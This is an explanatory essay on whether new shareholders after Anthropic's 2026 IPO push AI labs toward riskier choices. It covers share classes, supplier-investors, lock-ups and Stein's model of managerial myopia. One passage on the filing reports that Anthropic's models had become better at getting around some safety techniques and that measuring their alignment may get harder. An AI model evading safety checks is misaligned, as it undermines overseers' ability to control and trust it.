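# How a changing investor base after a valuation boom affects the risks AI labs take

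## The argument that new shareholders make AI labs less careful

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models among the most capable that exist. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are the best-known examples. The independent labs began with a small group of backers. As their valuations climbed, technology suppliers and large funds bought in, and on November 19, 2026, shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. The Irish Times' *Will Anthropic’s $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (2026) was one of several articles that autumn on whether the new owners will push a lab's managers to take more risks. Anthropic itself told prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

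### Shares, funding rounds and public offerings

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, and a lab has to commit to them and to data centers well before customers pay for the result. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) counted roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, compared with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The commitments are spread over years, but revenue at that level doesn't cover them, so Anthropic needs either very fast growth or outside money. It had raised $141 billion before its listing. Labs usually raise such sums in funding rounds, in which a company privately sells new shares to chosen investors at a negotiated price. Anthropic (2026) announced one in May that brought in $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion.

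A share gives its owner a claim on part of the company's profits, the right to sell the share, and usually a vote on who sits on the board. A company can separate these rights by issuing different classes of shares. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the ordinary Class A share carries one vote. The Class N share, mostly for business partners, carries the same claim on profits but no vote. A single Class F share, which belongs to the founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no claim on profits.

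The claim on profits is also more remote than it sounds. Mowshowitz titled one part of the reading "There Will Be No Dividends" (a dividend is a cash payment from a company to its shareholders). Without dividends, shareholders make money only by selling, so their return depends on what the next buyer will pay. The share price therefore matters to every shareholder, though that alone doesn't make anyone impatient, since a shareholder may plan to sell in ten years.

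In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public for the first time and lists them on an exchange. In its IPO, Anthropic sold about 1.10 billion new shares at $83 each, and existing holders sold another 24 million. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion that buyers paid. It raised a further $26.0 billion by selling shares privately at the same price to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The IPO was overwhelmingly a way to raise money, and early backers barely used it to sell their shares, though a public market makes selling much easier later.

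The other big change is that the market now reprices the company every trading day. While Anthropic was private, its valuation changed only when a new one was negotiated, so the May figure of $965 billion stayed fixed between funding rounds. Its first day of trading ended with a market value of about $1.76 trillion, and nine days later *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put it closer to $1 trillion. Managers, staff and journalists can all see a fall like that. A listed company must also publish accounts every quarter and disclose its risks to investors.

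### Risk appetite and safety trade-offs

A company's investor base is the people and institutions that own its shares, described by type, holding period and voting rights. Its risk appetite is how much chance of harm or loss its managers accept in return for speed, revenue or capability. Outsiders can't observe risk appetite directly, but they can sometimes see how managers settle safety trade-offs, which are decisions where more safety would mean spending more money, taking longer or losing ground to competitors.

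Delaying a release is the plainest case. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a company that has promised customers a model and reserved the computing capacity to run it. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a delay to leave a shortfall in the quarter's results. Sharma asks who could insist on the delay if the chief executive objected.

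Giving computing power to safety research is a less visible trade-off, because no customer is waiting for the result. Chips that are testing a model for hidden misbehavior can't serve paying users at the same time. The lost revenue appears in the current quarter's accounts, while any benefit comes from preventing an accident that nobody then sees.

Refusing a customer can also be expensive, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon. The company would not let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.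 Nolan notes that Anthropic warned investors that the case could harm its reputation however it ends, and that customers might delay or drop purchases. Anthropic's private investors did not prevent the refusal, which came nine months before the IPO, so it is a useful baseline for judging the company's decisions after the IPO.

The fourth case is pausing training altogether. A lab that stops alone gives its rivals time to pull ahead, and its chips and data centers still cost money. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark have argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. According to the newspaper To Vima, they proposed a global agreement with a way to verify that competitors comply, but this does not amount to an offer to stop first.

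### The argument in five steps

The claim that a changing investor base raises a lab's risk appetite rests on five steps, and different evidence bears on each.

1. A boom moves shares to holders who are more sensitive to the near-term price. Records of who owns the shares, and for how long, would settle this. It gains support if the new owners typically sell within months where the old ones stayed for years, and loses it if the buyers are mostly suppliers with business reasons to stay, or funds that hold a share whatever its price. Scale matters as well. At the first-day valuation, the shares that Anthropic's IPO put into public hands come to only about 6% of the company.

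2. Those holders' wishes reach the managers. Supporting evidence would be managers who change a plan after investors complain or the price drops, or whose own wealth moves with the price. A long price fall that changed nothing about the company's plans, its leadership or its access to money would count against it.

3. Managers respond by cutting spending whose benefits are late or hard to see. Economists call this managerial myopia, and it is the step that research on other industries can test best, by comparing similar companies whose owners differ in patience. If companies with impatient owners spend as much on research and maintenance as the others do, the step fails.

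4. Safety work is spending of that kind. Some of it plainly isn't. A model that deletes a customer's files loses the customer, so work to prevent that pays for itself quickly. Months of testing for a rare catastrophe look much more like the spending in step three. Investors who mark a share down on news of a safety delay would support the step, and customers who pay more for a safer model would weaken it.

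5. The labs' legal structures do not block the effect. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and a trust elects most of its board. One clear instance of directors or trustees holding back a profitable release against shareholders' wishes would do a lot of damage to this step. A power that nobody has yet had occasion to use is evidence for neither side. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", in Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

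The conclusion depends on all five steps. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance and treated the steps as independent would be only about 33% confident in the conclusion. This calculation is crude, because the steps are matters of degree and weak effects at every step could still change a close decision. But it is a reason to be wary of accepting the conclusion just because each step seems plausible.

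Externalities also complicate step four. Much of the harm from a serious AI accident would fall on people outside the company, while a shareholder can lose no more than the value of the shares. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Even patient owners therefore have a reason to underspend on safety. The argument about a changing investor base concerns only the extra incentive that impatience adds.

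### Four routes from shareholder to manager

Step two can work in any of four ways:

- Votes: shareholders elect directors, and directors hire and fire the chief executive.
- The share price: managers see investors' verdict on a decision within hours, and a falling price brings criticism and makes staff easier to poach.
- The supply of new money: a lab that expects to sell more shares next year has to keep future buyers willing to pay.
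- Pay: managers and employees who own shares gain and lose along with every other holder.

At Anthropic, the voting route looks weak because the founders' one share outweighs all the other voting shares combined on most matters. The other three routes don't depend on votes. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would discount the stock because of the company's public benefit duties. If they do, each new share brings in less cash, and caution becomes more expensive to finance.

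Pay may be the most direct route, because it works without any investor contacting the company. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that employees together held an estimated $232 billion in stock, and that each of the seven founders had a stake worth more than $20 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if staff make safety decisions that hurt the bottom line, "the stock price will react", and investors will then have reason to press the company. He was making an informed prediction about incentives, not describing a decision that had already been changed.

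### The opposite hypothesis

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion on the day of the listing. He promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems are safe, and said that its stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". His argument has merit, because a company with plenty of cash can survive a bad quarter that could bankrupt one close to running out.

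Anthropic has nearly $250 billion before fees, counting the IPO, the private sale and the $131 billion that Mowshowitz found on hand in the October filing. Losing a whole quarter's revenue, at the third-quarter rate, would cost about 7% of that, and delaying a single model would presumably cost far less. So for now, a shortage of cash is a poor excuse for rushing a release. But the computing commitments are several times larger than the cash, and they fall due whether or not the models ship on time. Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, including its effect on computing bills, obligations to customers and compensation. If a lab published the results, outsiders would learn more from them than from any promise to stand firm.

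Wide ownership could also help by making it harder for any one funder to pressure a lab, since the lab would have thousands of other possible funders. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* points out that a listing would reduce the company's reliance on Google and Amazon. This is plausible, but the company would still have ties to Google, which was among the buyers in the private sale, though the shares sold there carry no votes.

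Going public also forces a company to disclose risks that it could otherwise keep private. Anthropic spent about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page filing on risks. It told investors, among other things, that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how far they behave as intended) may decline. Outsiders can use such admissions, but companies write them for investors. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) stresses that securities law requires a warning only to the people buying the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for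 safety, so as to sound like a normal company. If that reading is right, the prospect of new shareholders had already changed how managers talk, which is some evidence for step two, although managers can change how they talk more easily than how they act.

### Competition as a rival explanation

A lab might also become less careful for reasons unrelated to who owns it. Anthropic cites its rivals to explain why it doesn't promise to pause alone. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the company's safety rules, quotes its reasoning that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while others with weaker protections carried on. The commentary calls this an excuse, and objects that the company took back an earlier commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the contest between the labs as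 a "race dynamic in the fog of war", and OpenAI has delayed its own IPO. Growth could also make a lab less careful. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, and a company of more than 5,000 people would face that difficulty under any owners.

Competition, headcount and valuation rose together during the boom, so any of them could have contributed to a lab's decision to loosen its safety rules in 2026. To isolate the effect of shareholders, a study would have to compare labs, or dates, with different owners but about the same level of competition.

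## Who owns the leading AI labs, and how that changed

Anthropic's ownership has changed a lot in five years, but only partly in the way the first step of the argument requires. Public buyers in its IPO got about 8% of the existing shares. About 42% of the shares are in a non-voting class held mainly by business partners, chiefly the companies that sell Anthropic chips and computing, which have reasons to keep their shares that don't depend on the short-term price. Most of the rest belongs to founders, staff and funds that invested before the listing, and how soon they will sell is still mostly guesswork.

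### Anthropic from 2021 to the IPO

Anthropic's first investors were mostly wealthy individuals, some of whom were already giving money to reduce the risks of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million round in 2021. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Anthropic said at the time that it expected to focus on research in the near term.

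Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round in 2022, when Anthropic had around 40 employees. The amount was $580 million, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, to which Bankman-Fried belonged. FTX went bankrupt that November. To repay creditors, its administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, a tiny fraction of what they would have been worth at the IPO. An investor who seemed committed to the mission had become a forced seller within a year, for reasons unrelated to AI.

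Google and Amazon became investors in Anthropic in 2023. Before the company's IPO, Google had invested about $23 billion and Amazon about $18 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

Large funds then invested in Anthropic as its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion that September, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in the May round. Anthropic said Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led that round, and Verdict lists Fidelity, Blackstone and Baillie Gifford among the other participants. But Quartz (2026) noted that big cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion raised, so Anthropic's suppliers provided nearly a quarter of the round.

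Several of the new funds, such as Coatue and D1, trade both listed and private shares. Some of the shift toward price-sensitive owners therefore happened before the IPO, although those owners had few chances to sell.

The public bought 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's $93.5 billion IPO, and seven technology companies bought 313 million non-voting shares in the $26.0 billion private sale. Anthropic named the seven as Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. After the two sales, Amazon held a non-voting stake of 14.6%, worth about $161 billion at the IPO price, and Google held a non-voting stake of 13.4%, worth about $147 billion. The public's shares make up 8.4% of the 13.4 billion in existence, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Their portion is about 6% if staff options and loans that can turn into shares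 are included.

More than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that ordered shares in Anthropic's IPO received none, and European investors fared especially badly, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic had considered reserving up to a fifth of the offering for retail investors, meaning individuals who buy for themselves, according to Dina's *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (2026). They reportedly received about 15% of the offering (Yicai, *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者*, 2026), which is a little over 1% of the company.

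An analyst quoted by Dina called retail money "less sensitive to price", which could mean that individuals will keep their shares when the price falls, or only that they will overpay at the start. They don't appear to have been very patient on the first day. CFi.CN cites estimates from Vanda Research, which tracks retail trading, that individuals' purchases and sales of Anthropic stock totaled $700–800 million, but their net purchases were only $50–60 million, so they sold roughly $85 of stock for every $100 they bought. This is weak evidence about the company's owners in general, because retail trades made up only about 1% of the value of the 857 million shares traded that day.

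### OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese labs

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donors, who owned no part of it. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman and others pledged $1 billion, though OpenAI received far less. In 2019 it created a commercial arm that capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, and in 2023 it agreed to invest about $10 billion more. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, with part of the money conditional on a corporate restructuring. When OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, Microsoft held about 27%, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation 26%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%.

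Suppliers then became more prominent among OpenAI's investors, as they had at Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon was to pay $15 billion at first and the rest once certain conditions were met. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion.

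Staff can also cash out without an IPO. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion. Employees who expect another such sale have a reason to care about the next valuation, even though the shares aren't publicly traded.

Musk founded xAI in 2023, financed it with money from large funds and Nvidia, and merged it with the social network X in 2025. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought the merged company in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of $1.8 trillion, in what was then the largest IPO ever. CFi.CN reports that about a third of the investors who placed orders got no shares. Retail investors made net purchases of $118 million on the first day, twice the figure for Anthropic, even though there was slightly less trading.

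Investors can own part of xAI only by buying shares in SpaceX, which also has rocket and satellite internet businesses, and they may buy the shares for the rockets. News of a delayed xAI model would probably move SpaceX's share price less than news of a delayed Anthropic model would move Anthropic's. Musk also controls SpaceX, so gaining public shareholders changed little about who could give orders. Google DeepMind is a more extreme case, since its only owner is Alphabet, Google's listed parent.

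The Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, months before their American rivals, and each raised only around $600 million. Alibaba and Tencent, which run cloud services and train their own models, had invested in both. Funds linked to Beijing and other Chinese cities had also invested in Zhipu. Such funds may care as much about building a local industry as about the share price, so they are poor examples of impatient owners.

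### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Amazon and Google make money from Anthropic by renting it computing power, keeping a fee when customers buy Claude through their clouds, and owning shares in the company. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". Customers who bought through the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in roughly 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, compared with 11% in 2023.

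For these two companies the shares have grown bigger than the contracts. Amazon's stake is worth more than all the revenue Anthropic has guaranteed it over the next decade, and revenue is not profit. Amazon also holds loans that could become shares and lift its stake to 23.6%, though it has so far kept to a 12% ownership cap that limits conversion. (The cap presumably uses a broader count of shares, since 14.6% of the existing ones would already break it.)

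Suppliers may be less patient owners than they seem because their stakes are so large. Lichtenberg notes that Amazon's private holdings gained $62.9 billion on its books between January and September 2026, mainly because of Anthropic. Even if a supplier has no plans to sell, its quarterly profit can swing with Anthropic's price.

Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock, but it expects to receive far more from leasing out TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google. *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL, puts the five-year lease at $125.2 billion and says Anthropic should be Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. Broadcom would therefore lose much more from a cancelled order than from a fall in Anthropic's share price.

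Some of the suppliers' money comes with conditions that reward particular behavior, and Google's conditions are the closest to what the argument predicts. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes a March 2026 agreement under which Google bought $10 billion of shares and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. The offer depends partly on targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the money tied to those targets if Anthropic misses them. If a lab holds back a model and loses sales, it could therefore lose access to financing too, which makes caution more expensive.

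It is hard to say how much it rises. Anthropic told investors that it had historically beaten the targets, but it blacked them out in the published contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Outsiders therefore can't work out whether Anthropic would miss the targets or still beat them easily after a three-month delay.

Amazon and AMD have tied investments in Anthropic to the hardware it installs. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received its chips and put them to work. As disclosed, neither condition requires Anthropic to release a model, so it could use all the new machines for safety tests and still collect the money. The pressure to release models comes later, when Anthropic has larger computing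 bills to cover from sales.

Broadcom's loans make it easier for Anthropic to start expanding, but they also make a long fall in revenue afterward more dangerous. Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion, but only to pay rent on its leased chips, and it never receives cash. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% on loans issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. At 9%, a dollar of deferred rent would become a debt of about $1.56 after five years. According to KSL, certain defaults could make much of the lease payable at once while restricting Anthropic's use of the loans to pay it.

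The minimum payments have a similar effect. Zinner explains that Anthropic can't leave its main Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts just because it needs less computing. It has more freedom with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that runs xAI's business. That arrangement should cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. The contractual arrangement gives a direct competitor, which isn't a major shareholder, some power over Anthropic's supply of computing that wouldn't appear in a list of shareholders.

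Going public loosened some of the conditions. According to the newsletter's later account, *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google's $10 billion purchase in the private sale used half of what remained of its offer, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward its commitment. Together they turned $12.5 billion of conditional money into cash that Anthropic can spend now. The $10 billion still available from Google is small compared with the nearly $250 billion that Anthropic held after the listing, so the revenue targets matter less than they would have a year earlier.

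The suppliers' interests also differ. Broadcom and Google both gain when Anthropic orders more chips, but Google also sells Gemini to many of the same customers and might gain business if Anthropic delayed Claude. Anthropic told investors that the conflicts of interest were "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. At most, the terms establish a general reward for growth.

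### How long each kind of owner is likely to stay

The holding periods below are inferences from what each kind of owner needs, since nobody has yet measured them for the AI labs.

| Type of holder | Likely holding period | Votes | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early individual backers | No fixed limit | Usually ordinary votes | Mission and profit, in varying mixtures |
| Venture funds | Until the fund has to return its money, often about ten years after it starts | Usually ordinary votes | A profitable sale before the deadline |
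| Large investment funds | Months to years | Usually ordinary votes | Returns that compare well with other funds' |
| Technology suppliers | Years, alongside their contracts | None for Amazon and Google at Anthropic | Chip and cloud sales, and the value of the stake |
| Founders | Possibly decades | Often more than their share of profits | Control, mission and personal wealth |
| Staff | From the first permitted day to decades | Usually ordinary votes | Turning pay into cash, future gains and the mission |
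| Retail investors | Hours to years | Ordinary votes | A higher share price |
| State-linked funds | Probably years | Varies | Industrial policy and profit |
| Nonprofits and charities | Long, with sales to pay for grants | Varies; the OpenAI Foundation appoints its company's board | Money for their causes, and sometimes control |

Private investors can be impatient, and venture funds are the main example. A typical fund raises money from pension funds and universities, invests it, and has to return it after about ten years, perhaps with a short extension. A fund that started in 2021 would be looking to sell its stake in a lab around 2031, whatever its managers thought of the lab's prospects. While a company is private, such a fund may press it to list or find a buyer. After a listing, the fund can sell its shares on the exchange or hand them to its own investors without the company having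 to do anything. Going public can therefore take some pressure off the company's managers.

The deadline doesn't apply to every early investor. Tallinn and Moskovitz have no outside investors to repay, and Sequoia announced in 2021 that it would move to an open-ended fund that can keep shares long after a company goes public.

Founders are hard to classify too. Anthropic's seven founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The company is also putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. A founder who gives shares away isn't trying to get rich from them, but a charity has to sell the shares before it can use them to make grants. The pledges could therefore put more stock on the market than if the founders kept their shares, though much depends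 on when they make the gifts.

Lock-up agreements, in which existing shareholders promise not to sell for a set time after an IPO, slow the change in ownership. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August that Anthropic was thinking of letting some holders sell in the offering while making others wait longer than usual. Existing holders ended up selling little in the IPO itself, but current and former staff and consultants, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch.

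The locked shares unlock in stages, with about 303 million available on December 15, the same number on January 5, and 353 million each on January 19 and February 2. If every eligible holder sold, the number of shares in public hands would rise from 1.127 billion to about 2.75 billion, or roughly a fifth of the company. Another 1.7 billion unlock on the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026, and more unlock after later results. Most of the change in ownership that the argument describes has not happened yet, and it may never happen.

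The lock-up timetable could itself make managers pay more attention to quarterly results, because staff and early investors will get some of their biggest chances to sell just after an earnings report, when a bad quarter would hurt the price most. This effect should fade as the lock-ups end. Anthropic's release decisions in early 2027 would be the natural place to look for it.

Sales by suppliers would also increase the number of voting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's non-voting shares generally become voting shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold some of its non-voting shares this way, the buyers would generally be able to vote, though the founders would still outvote them on most matters.

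Outsiders will find it hard to follow these movements. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships, only four of which both sides named. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same loans differed by $15.7 billion. Since contracts this large are hard to trace, a hedge fund's trades will be harder.

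Large American investment managers must disclose their listed US holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Their first reports to include Anthropic are due in mid-February 2027 and will cover what they held on December 31. The reports leave out individuals and most staff. They also show only what managers held on the last day of the quarter, so a fund that bought Anthropic shares on January 4 and sold them all on March 20 would never appear as an owner.

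## Short-horizon holders and the temptation to cut what investors cannot see

A short-horizon holder is an investor who expects to sell within months and so cares mainly about the near-term price, such as a fund that buys Anthropic shares in January and sells them in March. Such a fund doesn't necessarily have reason to want less safety testing. If other investors believed that more testing would make Anthropic worth more in 2030, the share price would rise as soon as they learned of the testing, and the fund could take its profit in March. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* likewise notes that when a company modernizes, a trader gains once the share price reflects the investment, which can be years before the investment pays off.

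Short holding periods do harm only if the share price fails to reflect what the company does. It may fail to reflect safety work because investors can't see most of that work.

### Myopia, impatience and bad judgement

Managerial myopia means giving up long-run company value to raise current earnings or the current share price. From outside, it can look just like ordinary impatience or bad judgement. Suppose a lab drops a $10 million testing program that would probably have saved it $20 million five years later, a return of about 15% a year. If the owners can earn 20% a year elsewhere, dropping the program is ordinary impatience and serves them well. If the manager wrongly believes that the tests never find anything, it is bad judgement. It is myopia only if the manager knows the program is worth having by the owners' own standards but drops it to lift the share price with a higher profit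 this quarter.

In principle the three respond differently to a change in pay. A manager who now has to keep all company shares for ten years no longer has a reason to be myopic, but understands testing no better than before, and the owners are no more patient. Some of the best research on the subject uses this difference.

### Stein's model: waste that fools nobody

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that myopia can last even when investors know that managers inflate earnings and won't pay more for shares because of it. Many economists had doubted this because they thought managers would then have no reason to inflate earnings.

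In his model, part of each year's profit is lasting and part is temporary, and nobody can observe the split. Investors therefore treat some of any rise in profit as lasting. Managers can raise this year's profit by skipping worthwhile work that investors cannot see, but the company loses more the next year than it gained.

Suppose a company would earn $100 million a year under good management. Everyone expects its manager to skip $10 million of useful work each year, at a cost of $20 million the following year. Once this is routine, the company gains $10 million from this year's cut, loses $20 million from last year's, and reports $90 million. Investors know the routine, so they add $10 million back and correctly conclude that underlying earnings are $100 million, but the company still earns $10 million a year less than it could.

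Stopping the cuts would lower the company's market value at first. In the first year without a cut, the company still bears the $20 million cost of the previous one, so it reports $80 million. Investors assume it made the usual cut, add back the $10 million they expect that cut to have cost in reported earnings, and conclude that underlying earnings have dropped to $90 million. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent loss of $10 million a year takes $200 million off the company's market value. Profit would recover to $100 million the next year, but that is too late for a manager who needs a good share price now.

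Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would do better if managers didn't pad their figures and investors didn't expect them to, but once investors trusted the figures, any manager could raise the share price by padding them.

### How much weight on today's price is enough

A simplified version shows how little attention to the share price it takes. Let a manager put weight *a* on today's price and 1 − *a* on the company's long-run value. Cutting $1 of unseen safety work raises the company's market value by *k* dollars and later costs the company *c* dollars, in today's money. The long-run loss is *c* − 1, because the company did save the dollar. The manager cuts when

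*a* × *k* > (1 − *a*) × (*c* − 1), which is the same as *a* > (*c* − 1) / (*k* + *c* − 1).

With *k* = 20 and *c* = 2, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A manager who gave 95% of the weight to the long run would still make the cut. (Stein's own formula gives about 4.5%, because in his model the company pays out the saved dollar at once and the manager counts it in full.)

A program with *c* = 2 can be well worth running. Suppose $10 million of testing lowers the chance of an accident that would cost the company $20 billion from 0.2% to 0.1%. The expected saving is $20 million, twice the cost. If investors took the extra $10 million of profit as permanent, cancelling the tests would add $200 million to the company's market value. At a weight of 5%, the manager counts a gain of $10 million against a loss of $9.5 million. The calculation leaves out any harm to outsiders.

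The threshold depends heavily on both numbers:

| Price gain per dollar cut (*k*) | Later cost of $2 | Later cost of $5 | Later cost of $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 4.8% | 16.7% | 48.7% |
| $5 | 16.7% | 44.4% | 79.2% |
| $1 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% |

A *k* of 20 is the extreme case at a 5% discount rate, since it requires investors to treat every extra dollar of profit as permanent. Stein derives the fraction of a profit surprise that investors should treat as lasting. If *q* is the variance of lasting changes in profit divided by the variance of temporary ones, that fraction is √(*q* + *q*²/4) − *q*/2. When the two variances are equal, the fraction is about 0.62, which makes *k* about 12 and the threshold 7.5%. When changes in profit are mostly temporary, *k* is close to zero and the temptation nearly disappears.

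### Does the model fit an AI lab?

One quarter's profit is a poor guide to what a young company, such as an AI lab, will earn in ten years, so Stein expected start-ups to feel less pressure over earnings. Stein repeats a joke among analysts of such companies: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Investors who ignore current losses may still watch some other number just as closely. This answers the common objection that investors can't be myopic because they happily pay for companies that lose money.

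For the labs, that number is probably revenue growth. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied how companies shift effort between growth and profit margins depending on which the stock market rewards. In late November 2026, Anthropic's market value was roughly 15 to 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That ratio is an average, so it doesn't show how far the price would move if revenue came in a dollar short. Still, it makes a large *k* plausible for decisions that affect sales.

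If so, labs would be tempted to cut different safety work than the simple example suggests. Growth-minded investors would hardly notice the savings from dismissing 50 safety researchers, but releasing a model a month earlier, or moving chips from testing to paying customers, would raise revenue immediately. A lab under this pressure could increase its safety budget every year while giving its testers less and less time.

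The model also requires that investors can't see the cut. Stein expected managers to spare factories and equipment, which accounts show clearly, and to cut spending that outsiders can't separate from ordinary running costs. A lab's data centers are among the most visible investments. Its safety work is mostly salaries and computing time, and outsiders can't tell from the total for research and development how much went into looking for dangerous behavior.

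Investors may be discouraging investment even when a company's share price rises after it announces a new project. Stein explains that a myopic manager approves only unusually good projects, so the announcement of one is especially good news. By the same logic, if a lab's shares rose when it announced a safety program, this wouldn't show that the lab spends enough on safety.

Stein gives one example in which accounting rules apparently changed what a company funded. In 1980 the chipmaker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to invest in young technology firms, whose losses at first didn't appear in its own results. In 1985 a change in accounting standards forced it to include them. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984 but only $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while research inside the company kept growing quickly. This is a single case, and there may have been fewer good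 start-ups to fund. But if what investors can see does affect what a company funds, a lab that published its safety spending as a separate line would have less to gain from quiet cuts.

### Pay and vesting dates

The weight *a* depends partly on how a company pays its managers. Managers paid in shares usually have to wait for them to vest, or become fully theirs. A manager who is about to sell shares cares about today's price, while one who can't sell for years has a reason to protect long-run value. The effect of share pay on *a* therefore depends on how much of a holding the manager will soon turn into cash, rather than on its total size.

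Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, tested this with 26,724 quarterly observations of chief executives, using pay data for 2006 to 2010. They measured how much stock was due to vest in each quarter, an amount boards had mostly set several years earlier. They used this instead of actual sales because an executive who privately expects bad news might both sell shares and cut investment.

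When one standard deviation more of their stock vested in a quarter, chief executives sold about $140,000 more of it that quarter. Growth in combined research and capital spending fell by an annualized 0.2% of the company's assets, which is about 11% of the average investment rate, or $1.8 million a year at the median company. Companies also became more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts, and executives concentrated their sales just after those forecasts came out.

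Edmans and colleagues found no improvement in other measures of efficiency, although one might expect some if the executives were cutting waste. Boards could have timed the vesting for quarters with few good projects only by predicting those quarters years in advance, and the result held when the researchers counted only older grants. The link between vesting and cuts was generally weaker at companies with more large shareholders, who have reason to look past current earnings.

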